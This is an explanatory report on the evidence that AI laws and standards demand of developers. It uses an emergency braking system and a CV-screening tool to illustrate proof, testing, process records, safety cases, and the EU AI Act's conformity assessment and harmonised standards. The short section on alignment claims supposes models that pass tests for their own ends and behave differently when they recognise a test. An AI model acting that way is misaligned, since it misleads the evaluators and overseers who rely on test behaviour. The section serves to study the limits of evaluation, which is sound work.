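# What kinds of evidence AI laws and standards require of developers

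## Four kinds of evidence and what each can show

AI laws, the technical standards that accompany them and AI companies' public commitments commonly call for developers to show that their systems are safe, but what counts as showing this varies greatly. Some rules call for test results, some for records of how the developer managed risk, and some for a written argument or just a signed declaration. A rule's *evidentiary standard* is what kind of evidence the developer must produce, how much of it is enough, and who decides.

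The rules also differ in force. A binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce, often with fines or a ban on sale. A technical standard is a specification published by a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following it is optional unless a law or contract requires it, though a law may reward those who follow it. Guidance is an authority's published view of how to comply, or of good practice, and creates no duty of its own. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can normally withdraw, although a company that publicly misrepresents its conduct may still be liable under general law.

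The four kinds of evidence are formal proof, statistical testing, process records and reasoned argument. Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because researchers have tried all four on it or on closely related systems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete account of SMIRK, a braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on example data rather than hand-written rules) examines the camera image. If the network recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

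### Formal proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a formal proof: a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precisely stated property. A verification program then outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, offers a practical test of whether a method counts as formal proof, which requires the method to produce something that a second, independent tool could check.

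A proof covers every input in a defined set, not just the inputs someone tested. For example, an engineer could prove that the braking system's ordinary code sends the brake signal whenever the network reports a pedestrian and the time to collision is under four seconds. Proofs like this used to take years of expert work, but that has changed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

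Those proofs cover only specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A proof about a brake controller would likewise hold only for a modelled car. If the model assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car could hit a pedestrian even though the proof is valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the model and the specification, because a checked proof covers nothing else.

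### Why developers test neural networks instead

The braking system's network is much less suited to proof than its ordinary code. One reason is that nobody can write down the property to be proved. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Developers train a network on labelled pictures because they have no rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

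Researchers therefore prove something narrower, usually *local robustness*. For a photograph x₀ that the network correctly classifies as "pedestrian", this means the network also classifies as "pedestrian" every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. A braking network with this property would tolerate slight sensor noise around that photograph, but the proof would not extend to a different photograph.

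Even the narrow property is hard to prove. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the usual shortcut, which is to compute for each layer a range that must contain all its possible values. These ranges can be wider than necessary. In their small example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges treats the two intermediate values as independent, each between −2 and 2, and arrives at −4 to 4. If safety requires a sum below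 3, the method returns "unknown" even though the property holds. The excess width grows with the number of layers. Better verifiers tighten the ranges or split the set of inputs into pieces, but the number of pieces can become very large.

How large a network can be formally verified depends on what one wants to prove. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, puts the limit at a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier from a benchmark whose networks have a few million weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in the field's annual competition had 138 million weights, though the properties to be proved there concerned changes to the pixels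 of given images. For proofs about the software that runs a network, with its rounded arithmetic, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

Developers can avoid defining requirements in terms of pixels by specifying how the whole vehicle must behave. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state, and Seshia and colleagues recommend stating requirements at that level. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) makes the same point about lane keeping, where a lane is hard to define in pixel intensities but the system's required behavior is fairly obvious. Verifying the vehicle's behavior still requires accounting for the network inside it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification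 of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out of the analysis and computes the weakest assumptions about its outputs under which the vehicle is safe. For a braking system, such an assumption might be that the network never misses a pedestrian in more than a certain number of consecutive images. Someone must then show that the real network satisfies the assumption, or monitor it on the road. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Păsăreanu (2025) models the network from its performance on recorded data and proves a bound on the system's error probability, so the proof relies on test results.

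### Statistical testing

A test needs a set of cases, a measure of success and an *acceptance criterion*, the level of performance, fixed in advance, that the system must reach to pass. The test produces an observed failure rate. If the cases are a random sample of the conditions of use, the tester can also calculate a *confidence bound*, a limit that the true failure rate exceeds only with a stated small probability. A tighter bound requires more cases.

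Borg and colleagues required that the network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and that false detections not exceed 0.1% of images within 80 metres. They then tested it on 208,884 simulated images not used in training. The recognition network alone missed only 0.18% of pedestrians, but its false detections exceeded the limit, at 0.21%. With the safety cage switched on, the system met both requirements: false detections fell to 0.015%, while misses rose from 0.18% to 3.2%.

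These figures support a claim about average performance on images like those in the test. An average can obscure weaker results on rare cases. The network with its safety cage found about 78% of pedestrians who were partly hidden behind something, but images of them made up only half a percent of the test set, so they barely affected the overall figure.

Passing a test also shows only that the system met the test's criterion. For the driving tests, Borg and colleagues picked 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. The criterion was that the car begin braking at the first possible moment, and it did so in all 25. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at 15.99 metres per second after approaching at 16. That pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, so perhaps no braking system could have helped.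 Still, a regulator would get a rather different impression from "passed 25 of 25" than from "avoided 23 of 25 collisions", though both describe the same results.

Test results may not hold in conditions that the tester never tried. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, had rated the 2023 Honda CR-V "advanced" at avoiding pedestrians at night, using a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests in which the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on a roadworker's outfit. The CR-V, driven towards it at 25 miles per hour, did not slow down under any of three levels of street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one of its trials, so the task was feasible. The CR-V's earlier rating was accurate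 for the standard dummy but did not cover people in reflective clothing. Random sampling does not remove this problem. Levy and Perl concede that a sample can miss a narrow region of inputs where failure is catastrophic, and that a bound no longer holds once real conditions move away from those sampled.

### Process records

*Process evidence* consists of records, such as logs, minutes, specifications and sign-offs, showing that an organisation followed a procedure. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items of evidence, including logs of how the team generated data, trained the network and verified it. Some of the 34 are test results, but many are records of work done. The team also held formal inspections of two key documents, in which reviewers read the text individually, met two weeks later to compare findings, and then checked that the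 authors had fixed each problem.

Such records are evidence that certain people did certain things. Levy and Perl object that process documentation makes no falsifiable claim about how a system behaves. They are right in the sense that a collision would not prove the minutes of a meeting false. A diligent team could complete every inspection and still ship a car that fails to brake for a roadworker.

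But test results depend on process records more than this objection allows. The 3.2% miss rate means little unless the test images stayed out of training, which can be established from a data log but not from the images themselves. The limit on false detections exists because a hazard workshop concluded that needless braking can kill and that the driver could do almost nothing to counter it. Process rules also suit fields where nobody can define a correct output. Kekatos and colleagues observe that professional fact-checkers have no formal specification of a correct verdict, and that four of the five commitments in their code of principles concern how they work.

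### Reasoned argument

A proof, a miss rate and a set of meeting minutes do not show that a system is safe without an argument connecting them to that conclusion. The most developed form of such an argument is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines the other kinds of evidence with explicit assumptions in a chain of claims, each of which a critic can challenge.

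SMIRK's safety case starts from the requirement that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The supporting arguments are that the network's requirements capture this aim, that the data fit those requirements, that the trained network meets them on unseen images, and that the whole system still meets them when the network runs inside it. Developers can also use such a safety case to explain why missing up to 7% of pedestrians in single images could be tolerable when the camera supplies ten images a second.

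The stated use matters as much as the conclusion. SMIRK's case covers only simulated rural roads in daylight, and its developers warn against ever using the system in a real vehicle. Even within that scope, the argument can fail if one of its steps is weak. The simulated scenes contain only what a script adds, so the network was exposed to very few kinds of non-pedestrian object, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the validity of their negative examples. The argument can also fail because it leaves something out, for example if nobody thinks of reflective clothing. A good writer can also make weak evidence seem convincing, so the choice of reader is important.

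### How much is enough, and who judges

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the pass mark and the developer measure performance against it. The authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound does not exceed the authority's figure. They compare choosing this probability to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility and engineering calculations cannot determine the right limit. For a braking system, they use aviation's threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This example illustrates the procedure but does not certify an actual vehicle, so whether a developer could meet such a threshold is still unknown.

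SMIRK's developers adapted the acceptance criteria from earlier research and ran the tests themselves, and three of them concluded in a meeting that the system tests had passed. This is consistent with safety standards for such systems, which, Borg and colleagues note, set high-level requirements for the safety case and leave the organisation to argue that its evidence is sufficient. Other rules may leave that decision to an auditor whom the developer pays, an official body, or a court, which typically examines the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

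Who judges the evidence matters more for some kinds than for others. A machine can check a proof, whoever wrote it. A safety case needs a reader with the expertise to find weaknesses in the argument and the freedom to reject its conclusion. Tests depend heavily on who picks the cases. For example, IIHS, which sells no cars, thought of testing with the reflective strips. A rule that requires test statistics but sets no pass mark and lets the developer judge the result may therefore require less than it seems to.

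### Alignment claims

An *alignment claim* is a statement that a model pursues the goals its developer intends, including when it is not being tested. An accuracy claim, such as "The network misses 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres", is about outputs over a defined population of images, and a sample from that population can support it. An alignment claim is about the goals that produce the outputs, and it also covers situations that no tester observes. Two models could give identical answers on every test, and so get the same accuracy scores, when one has the intended goals and the other gives good answers because they get it through the test.

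The CR-V failed with reflective strips because of a sensing problem, and the car did not recognise that the standard dummy was part of a test. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently because of it, so its good test behaviour is weaker evidence about hidden goals. Proof faces the same problem as it did with pedestrians, since nobody has a mathematical statement of "the goals the developer intends", and a general-purpose model has no obvious counterpart to keeping a minimum distance. A model may also pursue exactly the goals its developer intended and still get its facts wrong.

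## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law for AI systems on the European market. Its most detailed evidence duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the *provider*, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. Providers do not have to meet these duties yet. The main start date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were running late, and that complying without them would cost providers considerably more.

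### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include biometrics, education, employment, public services and law enforcement. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety legislation, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale, as MRI scanners do.

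A provider whose system has a listed use may still conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must write down that assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to authorities on request. For products, Parliament and the Council narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026 to exclude AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Cars and aircraft have their own legislation, to which matching requirements are due to be added later, so most of the Act would not apply directly to an emergency braking system like SMIRK.

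### Risk management and testing

*Article 9* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also include any risks found through monitoring after sale. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those it cannot remove. It must also inform and, where appropriate, train the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

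The provider's protective measures will usually leave some risk. This *residual risk* must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The phrase does not specify who judges, but in most cases it will be the provider. Article 9 sets no maximum probability of harm and contains no method for weighing harm to some people against benefits to others.

The provider must also test the system before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to an acceptance criterion. For a hiring tool, the metric could be the share of suitable applicants it rejects, and the threshold 25%. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians would have had the right form, and so would a limit of 40%, although an authority could later object that 40% was not appropriate to the purpose. Fixing the threshold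 in advance prevents the provider from looking at the results and then setting a limit that they meet. But Article 9 sets no minimum number of test cases and does not mention confidence bounds, although "probabilistic" might suggest them.

### Data, logs, instructions and oversight

Test results depend on the data behind them, which *Article 10* covers. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Act again sets no figure, such as a maximum share of wrong labels. The provider must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are meant to measure, what is missing, and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. If the provider can detect a bias only by using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, it may use those data under strict conditions,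 which include recording why other data would not be enough.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that include the system's purpose and level of accuracy. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs, which gives investigators a record to examine if something goes wrong. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) interprets this to mean that the people supervising a system must understand its limits and be able to intervene and override it. The evidence for this is a written assessment of the oversight measures, which can show that an override button works but not whether a recruiter with 300 scores to review will use it.

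### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

*Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It too sets no numerical threshold, but the provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

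The omission is deliberate, because EU product law normally sets the results a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, European standards that the Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A single figure would also make little sense for systems as different as exam graders and tumour detectors. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank's study of the accuracy and transparency rules, finds that even general criteria are hard to derive across so many techniques and uses.

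The word "accuracy" is ambiguous. In machine learning, it means the share of predictions that are correct. In its request for standards, the Commission used it more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring this takes four choices that each involve a value judgment: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Their example is a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is so rare, an app that never reported it could score about as well across the general population.

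The same thing can happen with a CV-screening tool, which selects applications for a recruiter to read. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people whom experienced recruiters consider suitable, and a provider compares two tools with a program that rejects everyone.

| | Suitable people shortlisted (of 100) | Unsuitable people shortlisted (of 900) | Correct decisions |
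|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80 | 120 | 86% |
| Tool B | 40 | 20 | 92% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Rejecting everyone scores higher than tool A on accuracy as machine learning defines it. If the provider counts missed applicants instead, tool A is by far the best option, since it misses 20% of suitable people and tool B misses 60%. If the provider cares about recruiters' time, tool B looks better, because two thirds of its shortlist is suitable, compared with 40% of tool A's. To balance these two metrics, someone has to decide how many unsuitable CVs a recruiter should read to avoid rejecting one suitable applicant.

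The choice of data matters just as much, because the data labels applicants as suitable based on the recruiters' judgment. If the recruiters tended to mark down people with career breaks, a tool that does the same will score well. A tool can also score well overall while serving one group badly. Tool A might find 72 of the 80 suitable applicants with unbroken careers but only 8 of the 20 who have had a break. Whichever metrics and data the provider picks, it still has to decide what result is good enough.

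Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that harmonised standards will settle these choices for providers. They also see a risk that providers will fall back on the superficial evaluations common in machine-learning research, which rank models against each other and largely ignore what happens when people use them.

### The technical file and the quality system

The provider collects its evidence in a technical file. Under *Article 11*, the file must exist before the system goes on sale, stay up to date, and "demonstrate" that the system meets the requirements. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents:

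- a description of the system, its intended purpose and its main design choices
- the origin and characteristics of the data, and how the provider labelled and cleaned them
- the testing procedures and metrics, with test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom the system will be used
- an explanation of why the chosen metrics are appropriate
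- the human oversight measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale
- the harmonised standards applied or, where there are none, the solutions that the provider adopted instead
- a copy of the declaration of conformity.

The file thus combines statistical and process evidence. Signing and dating a test report identifies who vouches for the result and makes the result harder to change later, but it does not make the test more demanding. Annex IV has no separate entry for the date on which the provider fixed its thresholds, so an inspector may have to look in other records to check whether they were set before the test. It also does not require an argument that leads from the evidence to the conclusion, so a provider could put everything a safety case needs into the file without writing one.

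One item close to the subject of alignment requires the provider to describe what the system "is designed to optimise for". The description records the developer's intention, but the model may have learned something else in training.

In addition to the technical file, the Act requires a quality management system under Article 17, meaning written policies and procedures for how the organisation works. Its 13 elements include procedures for design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and an accountability framework setting out management and staff responsibilities. Nearly all of this is process evidence, while the test results belong in the technical file.

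The 2026 regulation reduced the paperwork for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized companies, and the "small mid-caps" one size above them, may supply the information required by Annex IV in simplified form, on a template that the Commission is to produce and that outside assessors must accept. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of the quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same. How much evidence the simplification removes will depend largely on the template. A shorter description of the company's software would hardly hinder an inspector, but replacing the test logs with a summary could make it impossible to check a result.

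### Who carries out the assessment

In a *conformity assessment*, a provider or an outside body establishes that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 specifies the procedure for each category of system.

For all the uses listed in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outsider involved. This is called internal control, and Annex VI sets out three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, match what the file describes.

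Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications, which the Commission issues as a substitute for standards. Otherwise they must use a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. They can choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a public authority acts as the notified body.

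Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical file, with full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

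AI in regulated products goes through the procedure set by the product's own legislation, with the Act's requirements added. This often involves a notified body, but some product laws let a manufacturer do without one if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation confirms that such a manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains high-risk AI, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

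A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment, whichever procedure applies. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### A CV-screening tool from risk file to declaration

Suppose a company wants to sell a recruitment tool that profiles applicants. Annex III lists recruitment tools under employment, and because this one profiles people, the company cannot claim the exemption for systems without significant risk. The company will assess the tool itself, using the Act's internal control procedure.

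The company's risk file starts with the hazards. One is that the tool rejects suitable people with career breaks, many of them women who have raised children. Another is a foreseeable misuse, in which an employer rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. The company then sets its acceptance criteria, which allow the tool to miss at most 25% of suitable applicants overall and at most 35% in any group examined.

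In the test, the tool misses 20% of suitable applicants overall, which is within the limit, but it misses 12 of the 20 with career breaks, or 60%, which is over it. Article 9 puts design measures first, so the company removes an input that counts months of continuous employment and retrains the tool. It also gathers more test data, because 20 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The new version misses 60 of 200 suitable applicants with career breaks, or 30%, which is under the limit, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 36%, which is over it. Article 9 does not specify which figure must meet the limit. A careful company would have decided this before testing, because otherwise it could report only the 30%.

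An employee signs and dates the test report. Someone at the company must then judge whether it is acceptable that the tool turns away three in ten suitable people with career breaks. The applicants bear this risk but have no say in the judgment. The company puts the accuracy figures and a warning against automatic rejection in the instructions, and writes a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

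Once the technical file is complete, the company carries out the three checks in Annex VI. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, stating on its own responsibility that the tool meets the Act's requirements. After it attaches the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, and registers the tool in the EU database, it can start selling. It has to keep the technical file for ten years, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*. The company doesn't have to show the test reports to anyone outside it unless an authority asks for the file.

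The company could also delay all these requirements by selling its first copy before 2 December 2027. Under the 2026 regulation, a model already on the market by then stays exempt, including copies sold later, until the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Turning the duties into checks

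Annex VI requires the provider to "verify" and "examine" but does not specify how, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and sign the same declaration. Buscemi and colleagues propose a common list of checks to reduce this variation. They group the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divide these into 48 sub-requirements, and assign 66 verification activities to them. The activities come from standards, an auditing manual, data protection law and research papers. Each is either a "control", which checks a process or safeguard, or a "test", which examines the system's behaviour or properties.

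Of the 66 activities, 53 are labelled as controls and only 13 as tests. Even some of the tests only check whether someone else has tested, such as determining whether the provider has deliberately introduced faults to test the system's resilience. A different team might have drawn up a different list, but the imbalance fits the Act, which covers procedures and documents in far more detail than performance.

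The list's only activity for accuracy is reviewing the model's calibration, meaning whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model can still be useless. If a CV-screening tool gave each of the 1,000 applicants a 10% chance of being suitable, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 100 of them are, but it would not help a recruiter choose between them. A separate entry on documentation covers compiling performance results, again without a pass mark.

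Buscemi and colleagues tried their list on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. They provisionally classify it as high-risk, which is debatable because vehicles are mostly covered by their own legislation. The case still illustrates how one system generates many kinds of evidence. The developers ran it under heavy simulated traffic, attacked it with manipulated messages, and report its performance with confidence intervals. A human verifies low-confidence detections. Other entries only list work to be done, such as providing a datasheet or defining how long to keep logs. The published case shows what Scania would have to examine, but it includes no detection rate or threshold, so readers can't judge whether the system is good enough.

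### Should providers certify themselves?

Under internal control, a company that profits from selling a product also decides whether the product is accurate enough and its remaining risks acceptable. The Act's open terms make this more troubling, because the provider of a hiring tool chooses the metric, the data and the limit, and then assesses the results itself. The rules are also stricter for biometrics, which is hard to justify by the quality of the evidence. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, a biometric provider must go to a notified body, while the provider of a hiring tool still assesses itself, even though it lacks the same standards.

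The legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, and systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk (recital 125 of the original Act). Article 43 therefore lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III. When deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how effectively internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The concern about capacity has proved justified so far, since delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks were among the reasons for postponing the duties in 2026.

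A shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with self-assessment, but it is not evidence that self-assessment works. Providers do face some constraint, because authorities can later demand the technical file and impose fines. That deterrent depends on how often authorities check, and a rejected applicant will rarely know they have anything to complain about.

Sending every system to a notified body would solve only part of the problem. A notified body can examine the data and run its own tests, so it might well discover that a tool works poorly for people with career breaks. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which would have to apply the same terms, "appropriate" and "acceptable", without numerical thresholds.

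## How European standards fill in the Act's open terms

Most of the harmonised standards meant to clarify "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk are unfinished. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. By early December 2026, only the quality management standard had completed the whole process, and work on separate accuracy and robustness standards had barely begun.

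### From request to Official Journal

The process starts with a *standardisation request*, in which the European Commission lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It issued its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025. The requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts with experts appointed by the national bodies. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law and try to catch problems early, but do not vote or draft.

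A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national bodies and anyone else interested can comment. Normally, the committee deals with the comments before publication, and the national bodies may also hold a formal vote. In October 2025, with the work far behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure for the AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its enquiry could then be published without the formal vote, leaving the comments for the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

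The Commission then reviews the published standard against a checklist. Under the checklist, among other things, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. In February 2025, Commission staff tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together.

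If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until then. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What following a standard gives a provider

Citing a standard creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

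Without a cited standard, the company with the CV-screening tool has to demonstrate in its technical file that the tool's remaining risk is acceptable. If there is a cited standard, the company can answer that it followed it. An authority that disagrees must then show either that the company did not follow the standard or that the tool breaks the Act's requirements anyway.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, so a provider that follows a standard on logging still has to show by other means that its tool is accurate. Each cited standard has an annex matching its clauses to the Act's articles. Providers can use another method instead and justify it in the technical file. Even a provider that follows a standard must still go through the conformity assessment.

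The presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what, but it adds no evidence about the system. How much it indicates about safety depends on what the standard requires. A provider gets the same legal advantage from meeting a standard that sets a difficult test as from meeting one that requires only a documented procedure.

### Quality management: EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard covers Article 17, on the provider's quality management system. The Commission had asked for a new standard after finding that the international ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose.

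CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customers' expectations in its definition. Under the draft, providers set their own measurable quality objectives.

The draft distinguishes two ways of checking a system. *Verification* means confirming with objective evidence that the system meets its specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection or a review of documents. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests consulting the people likely to be affected or asking independent experts to review the system. *Validation* also requires that the specified requirements be adequate for the system's purpose. For the CV-screening tool, checking that it misses no more than 25% of suitable applicants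 is verification. Validation also involves asking whether 25% is a sensible limit for a tool that helps decide who gets an interview.

Under EN 18286, the company with the CV-screening tool would benefit from the presumption of conformity for its procedures under Article 17, but not for the tool's risks under Article 9 or its accuracy under Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it announces the published standard with the words "This standard changes everything".

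### Risk management: criteria without levels

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is the standard that most directly addresses how much risk is acceptable. It is still a draft, dated May 2026, and the German public enquiry on it closed on 11 November. It divides risk into the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

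The provider has to adopt a policy for setting the criteria, then set them for each residual risk and for the system's overall residual risk. After completing the steps in Article 9, it compares the remaining risk with these criteria. It keeps the records in a risk management file. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where probability and severity are harder to estimate than for physical injury.

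This approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels itself. But device manufacturers can often consult standards for their particular type of device, and an outside body examines many of the riskier devices. The provider of a hiring tool has no comparable product standard and no outside assessor.

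The draft places one outside constraint on the provider, which must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If competing tools commonly missed 15% of suitable applicants, a company would struggle to defend allowing its own tool to miss up to 40%. There may be no accepted practice for a new kind of system.

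Only the standard's table of contents, introduction, scope and definitions are free to read. The remaining clauses must be bought. The clause on testing runs to about three pages and covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. The definitions suggest that it leaves developers some latitude, since the thing tested can be a requirements document or a user guide as well as a software component. The test plan must be in writing, describe the objectives, means and schedule, and go into the risk management file. The report on a completed test "may contain statistical analysis", so a report with no confidence bound would still fit the definition.

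A one-page annex covers objective evidence, which the draft defines broadly as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". The annex concerns evidence for the choice of criteria, not evidence that the system meets them. If the company allows its tool to miss 35% of suitable applicants in any group, it might support that figure with data on how often human recruiters miss them. Such data could show that the tool is no worse than current practice, but not that current practice is good enough. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

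### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

For Article 15, the committee first planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, gives the title as "Transparency". Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN's entries for both projects give 4 August 2026 as the starting date and list no draft.

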